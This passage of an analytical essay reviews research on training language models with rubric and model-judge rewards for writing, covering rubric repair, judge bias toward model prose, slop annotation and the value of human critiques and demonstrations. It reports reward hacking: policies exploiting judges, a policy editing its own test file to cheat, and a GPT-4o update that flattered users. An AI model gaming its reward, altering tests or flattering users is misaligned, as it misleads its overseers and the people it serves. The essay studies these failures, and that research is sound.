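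It also claims that a reward that evolves with the policy removes the limit that external supervision imposes. That goes further than its description of the method, in which training extracts "evaluative knowledge already encoded in the model". Extracting this knowledge can be very useful, as the reply to the closed-loop objection showed, but it can't add knowledge the model lacks. If the model wrongly believes that readers want every mystery explained, better rubrics might lead it to apply that belief more consistently.

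### Repairing a rubric before training

Developers can also look for exploits before training starts and then keep the repaired rubric fixed. In *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), an attacker model writes an answer that meets every criterion but has a serious fault. One example correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia, an error that a rubric checking only the capital would miss. An independent judge confirms the fault, and another model revises the rubric to catch it. A reviewer then checks that the revision hasn't damaged the other criteria. The process runs for at most seven rounds and stops early after three consecutive rounds without an accepted revision.

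When Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite wrote the rubrics, the repaired versions identified the better of two answers 77.1% of the time, averaged over nine test sets, compared with 70.1% for rubrics written directly from the prompt and 74.0% for the best competing method. The attacker had to write an actual faulty answer, since accuracy was only 71.7% when it just described possible faults. More rounds helped at first, but the gains soon levelled off. The number of criteria hardly changed, so the improvement came from better criteria, not more of them.

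The researchers then used the rubrics to train three small Qwen policies on 2,000 real user requests. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, the repaired rubrics gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons, but the size of the advantage varied. They raised the 3-billion-parameter policy's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 15.6% to 24.3%, while the best competing rubrics raised it to 22.8%. For Qwen3-4B, the repaired rubrics raised the win rate from 40.0% to 42.4%, and the best competing rubrics raised it to 42.2%.

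Yang, Zhang and colleagues spend extra compute before training, which improved the rubrics without new human labels. Some of the benefit probably came from the models that wrote and checked the rubrics, which were separate from the small policies and likely more capable. Those models can also misjudge what counts as a fault, and their errors become part of the reward. The results don't show how much longer a policy could train before it exploited a repaired rubric. The attacker finds only the exploits it can generate, and the rubrics aren't repaired once training begins, even if the policy finds others.

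## Whether people find the output better

A model judged whether repairing the rubrics had improved the policy, as in most of the experiments so far. In some of the experiments that also used human judges, such as those with Sotopia-RL and the plain simulated user, people saw much smaller gains than the model did, or none. The rubric curriculum for fiction did better with human annotators, who preferred its stories 70.5% of the time.

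People and judges can disagree because judges tend to favour long, polished text that reads like a model's.

### Judges that prefer models to experts

Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Autoresearch*, tested whether judges can recognize expert writing. The team, mostly at Meta, took good computer science papers and removed one section from each, such as the introduction or the conclusion. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 then wrote replacements of about the same length as the originals. Without a length limit, models wrote sections two or three times as long, which tended to raise their scores.

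The same two models judged each pair in both orders. Without a rubric, they preferred the model's section to the expert's in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons, depending on which model wrote and which judged. With a standard rubric for each paper, generated from instructions that GPT-5.6 wrote, the model's section scored higher every time.

The rubrics made things worse because they listed the claims, methods and results that a section should convey. A model could meet most of these criteria by packing a summary of the whole paper into the introduction, while an author who sensibly left the results for later lost points. Mahmoud and colleagues found a similar imbalance in medical rubrics.

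Li and colleagues assumed that the expert's section was better than its replacement. That is plausible for well-written papers, but they didn't have people compare the two, so the judges may sometimes have been right to prefer the replacement.

*LitReview Arena* (2026) had experts compare literature reviews written by humans and AI. The experts ranked the human drafts first, but an automated judge gave them an Elo rating of 310 for overall usefulness, compared with 2490 for GPT-5.2's drafts. Taken literally, that gap means a human draft would win about one comparison in 280,000. The judge agreed moderately well with experts on whether a review covered the expected papers (a correlation of 0.55), but less well on whether the evidence supported the claims. The researchers suspect that the judge scores model-like fluency as quality, though these ratings alone can't establish the cause.

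Judges can also fail by giving everything nearly the same mark. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) compared automated ratings of research ideas with 25,139 expert ratings. Three language models used the same rubric and scale as the experts, and their ratings clustered slightly above the middle. Ratings this close together would make a poor training reward. Three leading reward models, trained on human preferences, also did poorly at reproducing the experts' judgements of novelty.

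### Meta's repair

Li and colleagues tried to fix the judge by using expert writing to improve its rubrics. Their method, called RL-XAR (reinforcement learning from expert-aligned rubrics), has four steps:

1. Collect passages by experts and have a model write its own version of each.
2. Have another model revise the instructions for writing rubrics so that the experts' passages outscore the model's.
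3. Train the policy with the resulting rubrics.
4. Look for remaining differences between the policy and the experts, and repeat.

They first tested the second step on 52 sections from 13 papers. On papers held out from the revision, the experts' average score went from 4.2 points below the model's to as much as 2.76 points above it. About three quarters of the change came from the model's scores falling from 7.6 to 2.7, while the experts' scores rose from 3.4 to 5.0.

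The instructions were to base the criteria on real quality, but any criterion that distinguishes people from models will widen the gap between their scores, even if it measures an irrelevant habit of style. To check for this, Li and colleagues applied the rubrics to human papers of different quality. Well-written papers outscored GPT-5.6 by 1.39 points, average ones by 0.95 and poorly written ones by 0.37. The rubrics therefore track quality to some extent, but either GPT-5.6 writes worse than weak academic authors or sounding human also earns some points.

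The team then trained Qwen3.5-27B for two rounds, with a much larger Qwen model as the judge. GPT-5.6 graded the results on a scale where the human original scores 10. The policy trained on the first two sets of rubrics but not on the third, which the team had designed to expose its remaining faults:

| Writer | First rubrics | Second rubrics | Third rubrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B, untrained | 8.1 | 10.4 | 8.4 |
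| After one round | 11.0 | 7.0 | 8.4 |
| After two rounds | 11.3 | 10.4 | 9.6 |
| GPT-5.6 | 8.5 | 11.5 | 9.4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 9.4 | 11.2 | 9.6 |

Li and colleagues rank each writer by its lowest score, which puts the trained policy first at 9.6, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 at 9.4. But the first round of training raised the score on the rubrics it used by 2.9 points, lowered it on the second set by 3.4 and left it unchanged on the third. Training had apparently introduced faults that the first rubrics did not cover. After the second round, the score on the second set had only returned to its starting level. The gain of 1.2 points on the third set is the best evidence of improvement, because the policy never trained on that set.

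Most of the frontier models also scored higher than the human experts on the second rubrics. Rubrics that identify one model's faults evidently don't identify good writing in general.

For stories, Li and colleagues had models continue passages from public-domain books. A single round of training raised the score from 2.8 to 8.2. The best frontier model, Claude Opus 5, scored 6.8, but it hadn't trained on these rubrics. For Wikipedia articles, the same method raised the score only from 2.7 to 4.0, while GPT-5.6 scored 8.9. They attribute the weaker result partly to the judge used in training.

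The story score also missed changes in the prose that a short program could measure:

| Feature | Human authors | Untrained | Trained | Trained with a style reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words per sentence | 17.1 | 13.4 | 27.1 | 19.7 |
| Paragraphs | 6.9 | 5.1 | 3.6 | 5.7 |
| Semicolons per 100 words | 0.91 | 0.15 | 1.44 | 0.93 |
| Rubric score | 10.0 | 2.8 | 8.2 | 8.2 |

Training doubled the length of the policy's sentences, from shorter than the human authors' to much longer. Adding a reward for matching human statistics removed most of this drift, but the rubric score stayed at 8.2. The difference apparently didn't affect the judge's score, though many readers would notice it on the first page.

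### Thirty-eight human judgements

Jason Weston, one of the researchers, announced the work in September 2026 with the words "Claim: we've solved the AI slop problem (!)". "Slop" is a popular term for generic, low-quality text that seems AI-generated. Novaknown's *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (2026) points out that the human evidence for this claim consisted of 38 judgements.

In 18 of the comparisons, the researchers judged sections written for their own papers without knowing which model had produced which. They preferred the trained policy's section to the untrained one's 16 times. In the other 20, they compared story continuations and preferred the trained policy's 19 times.

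These results are unlikely to be luck, even with so few judgements, because a 95% confidence interval for 16 out of 18 runs from about 65% to 99%. The bigger weakness is that both texts came from Qwen, so the test can't confirm that the trained policy writes as well as the experts, which its score of 9.6 out of 10 might suggest. The raters had also developed the method, so they may have favoured the kind of writing it rewards. Li and colleagues call both tests small preliminary studies.

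### What professional editors mark

Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text*, asked what people object to in AI slop. They collected definitions from 19 people in fields such as writing, linguistics and philosophy, and turned them into a list of seven faults. Three professional copy-editors then read news articles and short answers to search queries, said whether each text struck them as slop, and then marked the faulty passages. All three read the same 55 texts so that the researchers could measure agreement.

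The editors hardly agreed in their overall verdicts on whether an article was slop. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement, was between −0.12 and 0.11 for each pair of editors. On average they called 36% of the articles slop. Two people who each picked 36% at random would agree about 54% of the time, and the editors did little better. Another measure, which is more reliable when labels are uneven, gave 0.07 to 0.21, which is also poor.

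They agreed more about where the problems were. Between 64% and 80% of the passages that one editor marked in the articles overlapped with another's, although this measure doesn't correct for chance overlap. They agreed on some kinds of fault much more than on others:

| Fault | Share of the 55 texts with this label | Agreement, corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|
| Factual errors | 31% | 0.75 |
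| Bias | 33% | 0.73 |
| Too little information for the length | 49% | 0.55 |
| Incoherence | 51% | 0.51 |
| Irrelevant material | 69% | 0.24 |
| Unsuitable tone | 71% | 0.24 |
| Repetitive or formulaic structure | 75% | 0.15 |

Editors therefore agreed least about the most common complaints. This is a problem for reinforcement learning, which needs a single reward for the whole text. A panel could probably agree on a factual error in the lighthouse story but might never agree on the story's tone.

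The faults that made a text seem like slop also depended on its purpose. The editors were more likely to call a news article slop when it was irrelevant, thin in content, biased, incoherent or poor in tone. In short answers, factual errors and bad structure mattered most. A judge that applies one general standard of good writing would miss this difference.

Shaib and colleagues gave GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and o3-mini the editors' guide and asked them to label the texts. The models' agreement with the editors was close to zero, but that alone proves little because the editors barely agreed with each other. More worryingly, the models called only 3% to 8% of the texts slop, compared with about 35% for the editors. A judge that labels so few texts as slop would do little to train a policy to avoid it. When GPT-5 looked for one fault at a time, it marked 374 passages, compared with 135 marked by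 people, and on average the editors had highlighted only about 16% of the text it highlighted.

### Trained writers and general readers

Some regular readers of AI prose have lost patience with it. In *AI #176 Part 1* (July 2026), thezvi called it "increasingly a tough read" but wondered whether the people who mind are unusual. The blogger universalprior apologizes to readers in *On Slop* for drafting posts with Claude. These are only two people's impressions, but blind comparisons suggest that readers differ in how much they mind.

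For *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon had 28 writers from leading American creative-writing programmes imitate well-known authors in excerpts of up to 450 words. They prompted GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to do the same. For 30 of those authors, they also fine-tuned GPT-4o on the author's complete works. The 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers then compared human and AI excerpts without knowing which was which.

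The table gives the share of comparisons in which readers chose the AI excerpt. The figures for prompted models are calculated from the published odds ratios:

| Question | Trained writers | General readers |
|---|---|---|
| Better writing, prompted models | 27% | 57% |
| Better writing, fine-tuned model | 58% | 70% |
| Closer to the author's style, prompted models | 29% | 51% |
| Closer to the author's style, fine-tuned model | 74% | 80% |

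The trained writers clearly preferred human writing to the prompted models' writing, while general readers slightly preferred the models'. After fine-tuning, both groups preferred the AI excerpts. A detector identified 97% of the prompted texts as AI-written but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Clichés partly explained why the trained writers disliked detectable text before fine-tuning, but not afterwards. GPT-4o could therefore produce prose that these writers liked, but prompting alone wasn't enough to get it.

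Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026), in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, examined the reasons readers gave. General readers mostly mentioned flow, clarity and how easy a text was to follow, while trained writers discussed voice, imagery, syntax and the inner lives of characters. The trained writers preferred human writing in 82.7% of comparisons with prompted models, but preferred AI writing in 62% of comparisons after the models were fine-tuned. The design was nearly identical, so this isn't independent confirmation.

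On this evidence, model judges that reward polish may agree more with general readers than with trained writers. A developer who wants to please most users could accept this, but training with such a judge is unlikely to produce a policy whose fiction impresses novelists.

The results may not hold for current models or for longer stories. The task also favoured the fine-tuned model, because it had trained on everything the author had published, while the human writers were imitating someone else's voice.

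### How much can readers agree?

General readers in the 2025 study hardly agreed on which excerpt was better written. Their kappa was 0.08, compared with 0.41 for the trained writers. When two options are about equally popular, a kappa of 0.08 means that two readers chose the same excerpt about 54% of the time.

A simple model shows what this does to a measurement. Suppose each reader independently has a probability q of choosing the excerpt that most readers prefer. Two readers then agree with probability

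$$q^2 + (1-q)^2$$

which equals 0.54 when q is about 0.64. Even a text that is better by this standard loses more than a third of its comparisons. The majority of 25 readers would still identify it about 93% of the time.

Adding readers helps if they disagree because some are careless. If they disagree because their tastes differ, adding readers only gives a more precise estimate of what the majority prefers, and a policy trained on that preference will still disappoint the other 36%.

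Win rates are also hard to compare across studies, because the same improvement produces a higher win rate among readers who agree with each other more. The curriculum-trained policy won a larger share of its comparisons judged by human readers than the policy trained with a realistic simulated user did, but it may not have improved more.

### The same answer from every model

A blind comparison of two texts also can't show whether a model writes much the same thing for everyone. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) examined this using 26,000 open-ended requests from real users. In one test, 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time. Most of the answers compared time to either a river or, less often, a weaver.

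Repetition becomes a problem only when the same reader keeps meeting the same metaphor, or when thousands of people ask for something original and receive the same idea. This may be one reason frequent readers of AI prose find it more tiresome, even if individual texts haven't got worse.

The study also found that judges and reward models matched human ratings less well on answers that people disagreed about, so training on their scores could work worst where tastes vary most. But different models may produce similar output for several reasons, including similar training data, training on each other's output and similar rewards, and the comparison doesn't separate them. Some of the training runs described earlier did reduce variety within a single model. In one, 94% of stories began with the same line.

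### Two OpenAI models

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and endorsed dubious ideas, then withdrew it within days. According to OpenAI, the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had weakened the main reward, which had been keeping flattery in check. The update had done well in automated tests and a trial with users. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway.

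The new reward, the good test results and the testers' warnings are documented. The causal explanation is OpenAI's judgement, since it didn't publish an experiment that removed only the new reward. If the explanation is right, human feedback can fail in the same way as a model judge's feedback. A user may click thumbs-up on praise they enjoy, even if believing it leaves them worse off.

In the second case, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged in January 2026 that the company had got GPT-5.2's writing wrong. He said it had put most of its effort into reasoning, coding and engineering, and that it sometimes neglects one thing while concentrating on another.

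This is good evidence that OpenAI saw a problem and that writing had been a lower priority, but it doesn't show that training on checkable tasks damaged the prose. Li and colleagues suggest that such training may make communication worse, but they don't test this. If writing was only neglected, a developer could fix it by working on writing as well, without giving up any training on code.

### Has writing kept pace with mathematics and code?

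Li and colleagues think it hasn't. They describe models as superhuman on a range of checkable tasks but still relatively weak at writing. Their own scores for three successive versions of Claude Opus give a rough idea of recent progress, again with the human original at 10:

| Model | Paper sections | Stories | Wikipedia articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 9.1 | 4.9 | 6.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 8.3 | 6.8 | 7.6 |
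| Claude Opus 5.5 | 9.4 | 5.9 | 8.2 |

The newest version scores higher than the oldest on all three tasks, but only the Wikipedia scores rose with each new release. For paper sections and stories, one score rose and the other fell each time. These differences may partly reflect noise or the particular rubrics. GPT-5.6 gave all the scores.

Mathematics scores and story scores also have no common unit, so "kept pace" can only be a loose comparison. A rise from 60% to 80% on a mathematics test means that the model solved more of the problems. A rise from 4.9 to 5.9 on a learned story rubric means that GPT-5.6 rated the stories as closer to what the rubric describes, and no one knows how much of that difference a reader would notice.

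A better test would have the same readers compare successive models' answers to a fixed set of requests, without knowing which model wrote which. It would need both specialists and ordinary users, since they may disagree about whether the answers got better or worse. Each reader would also have to see many answers from the same model to notice repetition. The results would still reflect those readers' tastes at the time, and people who have since read thousands of AI-written texts might choose differently.

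## What a small amount of human input adds

Meta used passages written by human experts to repair its rubrics, so its results can't show what compute achieves alone. A more direct test keeps the training method roughly fixed, adds some human information and measures the difference. Four studies from 2026 come close to this by adding written critiques, reference answers, demonstrations and graded examples, although in two of them a stronger model supplied most or all of what a human would have provided.

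### Written critiques during training

Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, wanted to know how few expert judgements a training run needs. They trained Qwen3-8B to write 1,000-word stories, and Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, to plan the first experiment for a proposed AI alignment research project. Each policy's judge was based on the same model as the policy. A much stronger model served as the "expert", because no person could have graded as many answers as the experiment required. This model, Claude Opus 4.1 for stories and Opus 4.5 for plans, critiqued an answer in detail and then scored it out of 100.

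They report results as the share of a performance gap that each method recovers:

$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{J - J_0}{J_{expert} - J_0}$$

J is the average score the expert gives the trained policy, and J₀ is the average it gives the untrained one. J_expert is the score of a policy trained directly on the expert's own scores. That training took on the order of 100,000 graded answers and added 39 points out of 100 for stories and 18 for plans, so recovering 35% of the gap in stories means gaining about 14 points.

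In the new method, the policy trains against its weak judge, the expert critiques some of the policy's latest answers, and the critiques are used to update the judge before training continues. One kind of update changes only the judge's prompt, for example by adding a rubric based on ten critiques. The other fine-tunes the judge to reproduce the critiques and scores:

| Source of reward | Stories: share recovered | Plans: share recovered |
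|---|---|---|
| Judge without critiques | 8% | 39% |
| Critiques in the judge's prompt | up to 35%, with 50 times fewer expert judgements | about 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| Judge fine-tuned on critiques | about 80%, with up to 20 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |
| Judge fine-tuned on more critiques | 100%, with 3 times fewer | 100% |

Adding critiques to the judge's prompt helped for stories but not for plans. However, most of the roughly 3,000 expert judgements were used to choose between rubrics and to check whether the policy had started to get worse. Even the judge without critiques depended on the expert, because Ye and Benton used the expert's scores to decide at which step to stop training.

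The critiques mattered more than the scores. When Ye and Benton trained a judge on scores alone, with as many graded stories as in their largest fine-tuning run, the policy began to exploit it within 200 steps of every update. A judge trained on critiques alone did as well as one trained on both. From a critique, the judge can learn whether the problem was the dialogue or the ending, which it can't learn from a score of 62.

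A human expert would take longer to write a critique than to give a score, though. Even with twenty times fewer judgements, experts would have to write about 7,500 critiques. At 15 minutes each, that would take 1,875 hours, or about a year of full-time work.

The main weakness is that Opus both supplied the feedback and measured the result. The policy learned to give answers that Opus rates highly, and human experts are likely to be less consistent than one model with one prompt. Ye and Benton also ran each method only once or twice. When they trained directly on the expert's scores, even with unlimited access to them, the policy's answers eventually collapsed into a narrow range, and they had to stop those runs by hand.

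### Reference answers for the judge

Shi and colleagues, who found that reference answers make judges more accurate, also tested whether reference answers improve training. They had DeepSeek-V3 write one for each of 60,000 instructions, at a total cost of about $40, and fine-tuned two small policies on these answers. Each policy then wrote five new answers per instruction and compared every pair itself, either with or without the reference answer. A final round of training made the policy's top-ranked answer more likely relative to its lowest-ranked one.

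GPT-4 models scored the results on two benchmarks, AlpacaEval (AE) and Arena-Hard (AH):

| Training | Llama-3-8B, AE | Llama-3-8B, AH | Qwen2.5-7B, AE | Qwen2.5-7B, AH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 25.0 | 27.1 | 14.4 | 23.4 |
| Fine-tuned on references | 53.9 | 42.2 | 48.8 | 56.5 |
| Then self-judging without references | 67.5 | 53.8 | 65.1 | 71.8 |
| Then self-judging with references | 73.1 | 58.7 | 70.0 | 74.1 |

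Self-judging without references added 11.6 to 16.3 points, and showing the judge the references added another 2.3 to 5.6. This is reasonable evidence that more compute alone improves the output, since most of the second-stage gain needed no reference in the judge's prompt. But both policies had already learned from DeepSeek-V3's answers, so neither version shows what self-judging would have achieved without outside help. The references helped most in coding and mathematics. For creative tasks, the benefit was smaller with Qwen but still considerable with Llama.

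All of this training used references written by models. The researchers tested human-edited references only for their effect on judges' accuracy, using 319 pairs of answers designed to mislead judges. One researcher edited 23 of GPT-4o's references without seeing the answers to be compared. With the edited references, four strong judges agreed with human annotators 1.6 to 1.9 percentage points more often. GPT-4o's rise from 86.8% to 88.4% is weak evidence because the researchers had picked the 23 cases from those it got wrong, so the edits could correct its mistakes but were unlikely to cause new ones. The other three judges' gains are more convincing, but nobody trained a policy with the edited references.

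### Human demonstrations and a checker

Demonstrations can teach a policy things that a checker doesn't measure. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, trained a second model, the discriminator, to tell human work from the policy's. The policy's reward for answer y to prompt x is

$$R(x,y) = C(x,y)\,D(\phi(y),x)$$

where C is 1 if the answer passes the checker and 0 if it fails, and D is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a person wrote the answer. The function φ selects what the discriminator sees. An answer that looks human but fails the check earns nothing.

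The cleanest test was fixing bugs in Python programs, with 22,000 human fixes as demonstrations and unit tests as the checker. Training with both the discriminator and the checker raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 50% to 65%, about the same as training with the checker alone. But the policy trained with only the checker tended to rewrite whole programs, despite instructions not to. Adding the discriminator made the edits about as small as human ones. Training on the discriminator's reward alone also kept the edits small but didn't improve accuracy, so the demonstrations affected the style of the fixes, not their correctness.

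For stories, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite replaced the checker, judging whether each new story was better than the human one for the same prompt. Llama-3.1-8B trained with 25,000 well-rated stories from Reddit. Training with both the judge's and the discriminator's rewards raised its win rate against human stories from 2% to 22%, with GPT-5.5 as the reference judge. Training with the judge's reward alone did marginally better, but more than half of the resulting stories had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of the human ones, and about 30% were overwritten. Adding the discriminator kept the stories more varied and closer to the human ones.

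A developer who looked only at the win rate would conclude that the human stories had added nothing. It is unclear whether readers would notice the greater variety, because GPT-5.5 also labelled the features used to measure it. The human stories still won 78% of the comparisons, so neither policy came close to matching them.

The fixes and stories are more than a small amount of human input, although people had already written them for other purposes. Damani and colleagues also had to choose what to give the discriminator. When they gave it whole stories, it relied heavily on length, and the policy's stories swung between long and short. Giving it summaries of plot, style and tone made training more stable, so the human input also included a judgement about which features matter.

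### About a hundred graded examples

Bansal, Amer and colleagues used far less human input in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026). They work for Vanguard, an investment company, and were interested in financial search, but their experiment used Natural Questions, a public set of general questions. The model they trained, Qwen3-1.7B, rewrites each question as a search query, and a fixed search system then looks for passages that contain the answer.

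Experts graded about 100 rewritten questions and explained their grades. The researchers turned the explanations into a rubric with four weighted criteria: keeping the question's meaning, keeping its names and dates, being specific, and being well formed. They checked the rubric against human grades that they had held back, and a frozen judge then applied it throughout training. The reward combined the judge's score with a search score:

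$$R = a\,R_{search} + (1-a)\,R_{rubric}$$

The main measure was recall, here the percentage of questions for which the search system placed a correct passage in its top three. The last column gives the share of groups of eight rewrites whose rewards differed, so that GRPO had something to learn from:

| Reward | Recall in top three | Groups with different rewards |
|---|---|---|
| No rewriting | 71.91% | – |
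| Found or not found | 67.96% | 6.5% |
| Graded search score | 71.94% | 41.4% |
| Graded search score and expert rubric | 73.62–74.00% | 43.9–44.6% |

The reported improvement of "up to 6%" compares the last reward with the found-or-not-found reward, which did worse than leaving the question unchanged. The expert rubric alone added about two points. Recall was almost the same whether the rubric made up 15%, 30% or 45% of the reward. With about 9,000 test questions, the two-point gain is unlikely to be sampling error, though another training run might give a different result.

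The search score counts passages that contain the correct answer, although Bansal and colleagues describe the method as not needing one for each question. The policy therefore learned from the answers to about 79,000 training questions as well as from the experts' 100 examples. The study also didn't test a rubric written by a model. The four criteria are fairly general, and a model might have written similar ones without expert help, as models do in many systems that generate rubrics. The two-point gain comes from adding an expert rubric and a judge together, so the experts' own share could be smaller.

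### How the gains compare

The table sets the result without each input beside the result with it:

| Input | Source | Amount | Without it | With it | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critiques of stories, to fine-tune the judge | Claude Opus 4.1 | About 7,500 | 8% of gap | About 80% of gap | Claude Opus 4.1 |
| Critiques of research plans, to fine-tune the judge | Claude Opus 4.5 | A tenth of direct training | 39% of gap | 100% of gap | Claude Opus 4.5 |
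| References for a judge in training (Llama, AlpacaEval) | DeepSeek-V3 | 60,000 | 67.5 | 73.1 | GPT-4 |
| Edited references, tested on GPT-4o as judge | One researcher | 23 | 86.8% accuracy | 88.4% accuracy | Human labels |
| Bug fixes | Programmers | 22,000 | About 65% fixed, with large rewrites | 65% fixed, with small edits | Programs |
| Stories | Reddit users | 25,000 | Slightly over 22% wins, less variety | 22% wins, more variety | GPT-5.5 |
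| Graded search queries, turned into a rubric | Experts | About 100 | 71.9% recall | 74.0% recall | Program |

The scales differ too much to rank the kinds of input by value for money, but the largest gains are in the study where one model both wrote the critiques and measured their effect. When people supplied the input, the main score improved little or not at all, though other measures improved in bug fixing and fiction. Only the test of edited references used human verdicts as the standard, and it measured a judge's accuracy, not a policy's output. Nobody in these comparisons asked readers whether a policy trained with human input wrote better than one trained without it.

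### Pay once, or keep paying?

A defender of compute can reply that human input is needed only once. The experts graded about 100 rewritten queries, and one pass through the training questions, with eight rewrites each, then produced about 632,000 rewards, or more than 6,000 per graded query. If computation keeps getting cheaper, the human share of the cost will become negligible, and "compute alone" will be nearly true in practice.

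The counterargument is that the experts' input becomes outdated, because they commented on answers that the policy no longer gives. Ye and Benton have the most direct evidence. They trained a new policy with the judge from each successive round of feedback. On answers close to the starting model's, all the judges agreed with the expert about equally well. After several hundred steps, the judges from later rounds agreed with the expert more. Judges from the second and third rounds recovered the whole gap, but the one that had seen feedback only on the starting model's answers did not.

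This experiment also provides some support for the case for more compute. The later judges received no further feedback during the new runs, so critiques collected once, at several stages of training, were enough to train the same model again. The later judges had also seen more critiques in total, so the benefit may have come partly from quantity. A different starting model might make different mistakes, and judges in Meta's RLLM experiments were slightly less useful when they had trained on another model's answers.

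For a policy's first run, the amount of human input grows with the length of training. In the story fine-tuning runs that used the fewest critiques, the expert critiqued 3,000 answers at the start and another 1,500 every 500 steps. After the start, that is three critiques for every 64 stories the policy wrote, or about one story in 21. Fewer might have been enough, but Ye and Benton didn't test smaller updates. On this schedule, doubling the length of a run doubles the number of later critiques, so the expert's work is hard to describe as a one-time effort.

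Updating the judge's prompt was less effective than updating its weights. With rubrics in the prompt, the policy improved little after the first update, even though the expert had critiqued its latest answers. Ye and Benton also found the damage hard to undo once a policy had learned to exploit its judge, so late feedback can help less than early feedback.

Demonstrations may last longer, because the discriminator can keep comparing the same human work with the policy's latest answers. An ideal discriminator gives an answer with feature z the score

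$$D^*(z) = \frac{\rho(z)}{\rho(z)+\pi(z)}$$

where ρ(z) is how often the feature occurs in human work and π(z) how often it occurs in the policy's. Suppose tone is the only feature, and 10% of human stories are ominous but 50% of the policy's are. An ominous story then scores 0.1/(0.1 + 0.5), or 0.17, and any other story scores 0.64. If the policy overreacts until only 5% of its stories are ominous, the scores become 0.67 and 0.49, and ominous stories are favoured again. The human stories never changed, but the reward did.

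Damani and colleagues saw something similar in an arithmetic task where the policy could cheat by editing its own test file. Cheating increased around step 30, then fell to almost zero, apparently because the discriminator had learned to recognize it. It fell even though a tenth of the demonstrations, which came from OpenAI's o4-mini, also contained cheating. Policies trained on the flawed test alone cheated more than 96% of the time, even with a KL penalty.

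The discriminator is the best case for collecting human input only once, but it rewards stories for resembling the human demonstrations, so it can't distinguish an unusual story that is bad from one that is better than the demonstrations. Standards also change for reasons unrelated to the policy. Bansal and colleagues call their experts' work a "small, fixed investment", yet they advise rechecking the rubric whenever the field, the documents or the experts change.

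### Equal budgets of time and compute

None of the four studies compares a policy trained with a budget of human time to one trained with the same budget spent on computation. Ye and Benton count expert judgements carefully but don't compare their cost with that of a larger judge or more judging. Shi and colleagues don't test what the same money would have achieved without references. The other two studies added computation along with the human input and didn't give their baselines any to match. Damani and colleagues trained a discriminator alongside the policy, and Bansal and colleagues ran a judge on every rewrite.

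At an assumed $50 an hour, an editor who spent a year writing 7,500 critiques would cost about $94,000. At the prices Plesner and colleagues recorded for grading medical answers with Claude Opus 4.6, the same money would pay for grading about 700,000 answers, several times as many as Ye and Benton's direct training used. Hiring the editor would be worthwhile only if Opus judges stories less well than a good editor does, in which case buying more of its grades would repeat its mistakes. To test this, a study would have to train one policy on the editor's critiques and another on Opus grades costing the same amount, then have readers compare the stories without knowing which policy wrote each one.
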